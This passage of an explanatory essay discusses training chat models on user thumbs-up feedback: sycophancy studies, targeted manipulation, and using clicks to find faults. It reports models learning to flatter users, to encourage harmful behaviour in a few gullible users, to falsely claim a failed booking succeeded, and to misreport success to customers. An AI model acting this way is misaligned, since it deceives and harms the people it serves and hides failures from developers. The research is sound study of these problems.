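Meta's test on users measured engagement, though, rather than quality. The seventh version of the characters scored 50.5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for a standard Llama model of the same size. That gap may be acceptable for characters meant for social conversation, but it would not have shown up in the engagement figures.

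### Sycophancy in paid comparisons

Thumbs would be a worse source than paid comparisons only if annotators resisted flattery better than users do. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in comparisons that Anthropic had bought from crowdworkers. They took 15,000 pairs of responses and had GPT-4 describe how the two in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature affected the annotators' choices:

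$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if response A has more of feature i than B does, −1 if it has less, and 0 if they are equal. Each $\alpha_i$ measures the influence of feature i, and σ is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. With these features alone, the formula predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

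Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest influences on which response annotators preferred. But no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so a response that agreed with the user would beat an otherwise equal one at most about 56% of the time. The annotators also favoured truthful responses.

Sharma and colleagues then wrote a harder test using 266 common misconceptions. In each case, a user stated the misconception, one response agreed persuasively, and another explained why the user was wrong. Crowdworkers mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They had no access to the internet. They also did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had less reason than a real user to enjoy the agreement.

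The reward model behind Claude 2 usually scored the full correction higher too, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. When the correction gave no explanation, the sycophantic response scored higher 95% of the time. The sycophantic responses were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 samples. The figures therefore show how the reward model scores very persuasive sycophancy, which training might eventually produce, not how often it rewards sycophancy in ordinary use.

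Agreeing with the user is often correct, so an annotator who prefers a response that agrees may just be preferring the right answer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, accounted for this by having a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how agreeable each response was, in three collections of human choices. Paid crowdworkers made the choices in Anthropic's collection, visitors to Arena made those in the second, and annotators in five countries made those in the third, Community Alignment, which was designed to capture differences in values.

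The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Comparisons | Anthropic | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low-stakes claims | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
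| High-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Overall, people only slightly preferred agreement, and in all three collections the two responses were most often equally agreeable. The collections differed when someone made an invalid claim about a moral question or another person, where a good response should push back. Visitors to Arena then favoured the more agreeable response by a wide margin, while paid annotators showed little preference or leaned the other way. When the stakes were high, visitors' preference for agreement was also stronger, while crowdworkers' was weaker.

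This supports the suspicion that people judge less strictly when the question is their own, but it does not prove it. The three collections contain different prompts and responses, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that the instructions given to annotators also affect their choices. If the difference is real, replacing thumbs buttons with side-by-side choices would not remove it, because the same users would still be judging. Arena's visitors were also comparing two responses.

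Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any preference training, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in most of the others.

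These results make it harder to blame sycophancy in general on annotators, but they are little evidence about thumbs-up feedback, since the open models were not trained on clicks from a chat product. If other chat models wrote the fine-tuning examples, flattery in them could also have come from those models' earlier preference training. Sharma and colleagues point out that training with a reward that strongly discouraged sycophancy should remove it, wherever it came from. Rewards based on annotators' comparisons or users' clicks have not reliably removed it.

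Annotators have their own weaknesses, such as a preference for longer answers, but a developer can at least instruct them to mark down flattery.

### Learning whom to flatter

A chat model also has more information about its users than about the annotators who judge its responses. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how a model might use that information. They repeatedly trained small models on thumbs feedback from simulated users, using a version of Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. Another language model played the users and determined their reactions.

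In one setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a few gave good ratings to encouragement to give in. The descriptions of these few suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when they were not described as gullible.

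To see why 2% can be enough, suppose that 98 of 100 users give a point for honest advice and take one away for harmful encouragement, and that the other two do the reverse.

| What the model does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 96 |
| Encourages everyone | −96 |
| Encourages only the two susceptible users | 100 |

The model gains only four points by treating the two users differently, but reinforcement learning optimises for any improvement. Average satisfaction rises slightly, which would not alarm the developer. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change either, because they lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

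Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even as three quarters of the total, did little to stop the harmful behaviour, although it improved the scores on those tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not always. In a travel-booking task where the booking tool failed, the chatbot first learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out such lies, it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning bad weather.

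Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its response. The model can learn tricks that work on annotators in general but cannot adapt to one person's weaknesses. Annotators who chat with the model before judging, as Anthropic's early ones did, lose some of this protection.

This 2024 experiment used models that are now obsolete and involved no real people, but later research supports parts of the argument. In Kongsilp's simulated customer service, nobody designed the customers to reward deception, but they thanked the agent even when it had failed in ways they could not see. The larger model learned from their thanks, and its success rate on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2% in 30 days. Models that learned from the true outcomes reached 35%.

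*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) provides evidence from real clicks in a study of conversations with Claude. An automated system flagged conversations that could distort people's beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over decisions that depend on their values. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' belief that they were being persecuted. In others, it scripted whole romantic exchanges, including how many hours to wait before replying.

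Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher than average share of thumbs-up. Some people sent messages Claude had written for them, then later said they regretted it and felt the words were not their own. A thumbs-up given when the message was written would not record that regret.

The study does not show that users' clicks caused the behaviour, or that most of the flagged conversations did any harm. Severe cases were rare, with the most common kind occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But rare cases are still a concern if a model can learn to behave differently with a small group of users. The researchers also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes preferred the more disempowering one, so a developer can't assume that a conventional reward will correct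 the errors in users' ratings.

### Using clicks to find problems

Even if most of these criticisms are right, the best argument for keeping the thumbs buttons is that users come across failures that annotators never see, because annotators work from a limited set of prompts. OpenAI counted user feedback among the signals it watched in the two days before it withdrew the GPT-4o update.

Nie and colleagues describe a failure of this kind. Meta's characters sometimes replied in English to people writing in Hindi, or added unrequested English translations. The reward model made this worse by preferring English responses even to Hindi prompts. After finding the problem in users' conversations, the developers collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model and added training examples. On a set of difficult cases, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. The developers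 do not say whether thumbs-down clicks led them to the problem, but clicks are an obvious way to find such conversations among millions.

Clicks can make expert time go much further. Suppose that 10% of responses contain a serious fault, and that users click thumbs down on 2% of faulty responses and 0.2% of sound ones. Then

$$\text{faulty share of thumbs-down} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.02}{0.1 \times 0.02 + 0.9 \times 0.002} \approx 53\%$$

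An expert who reviews responses that users gave a thumbs-down will find a fault in about half of them, compared with one in ten for responses chosen at random. If each review costs $95, finding a fault costs about $180 instead of $950. The developer can then sample new responses to the same prompts and pay experts to compare them. Because the experts decide which response is better, a user who complained about a justified refusal would waste some of the experts' time but would not teach the model to comply.

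This works only for faults that users notice. If users cannot tell that a response is wrong, they will click thumbs down on it no more often than on a sound one, and the expert will again find one fault in every ten responses. If the faulty responses are also more confident and pleasant, so that users click thumbs down on only 0.1% of them, just 5% of the responses with a thumbs-down will be faulty. Experts would then find more faults by reviewing a random sample. A developer therefore needs to review some responses that nobody complained about, including some with a thumbs-up.

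Choosing prompts by their scores alone can also mislead. Nie and colleagues first looked for difficult prompts by picking those whose responses had low average reward scores. Longer conversations tended to score lower for reasons unrelated to quality, so role-play and romance appeared four times as often as they should have. The researchers got better results by picking prompts for which several responses to the same prompt varied widely in score. A developer who sends prompts to experts could do the same within the topics that draw the most complaints, so that the experts would be more likely to see responses that differ in quality.

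Clicks can also help developers monitor a model after release. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest flagging a topic when its corrected quality estimate falls below a threshold, such as 70%, and the estimate is precise enough to trust. They weight topics by how often people raise them, so a small group of frequent clickers cannot decide what the engineers work on.

Changes in feedback data over time are hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They could not tell whether Claude had changed, people had come to trust it more, or different people had started giving feedback. To rule out the last explanation, a developer would need to track a random sample of all conversations, including unrated ones.
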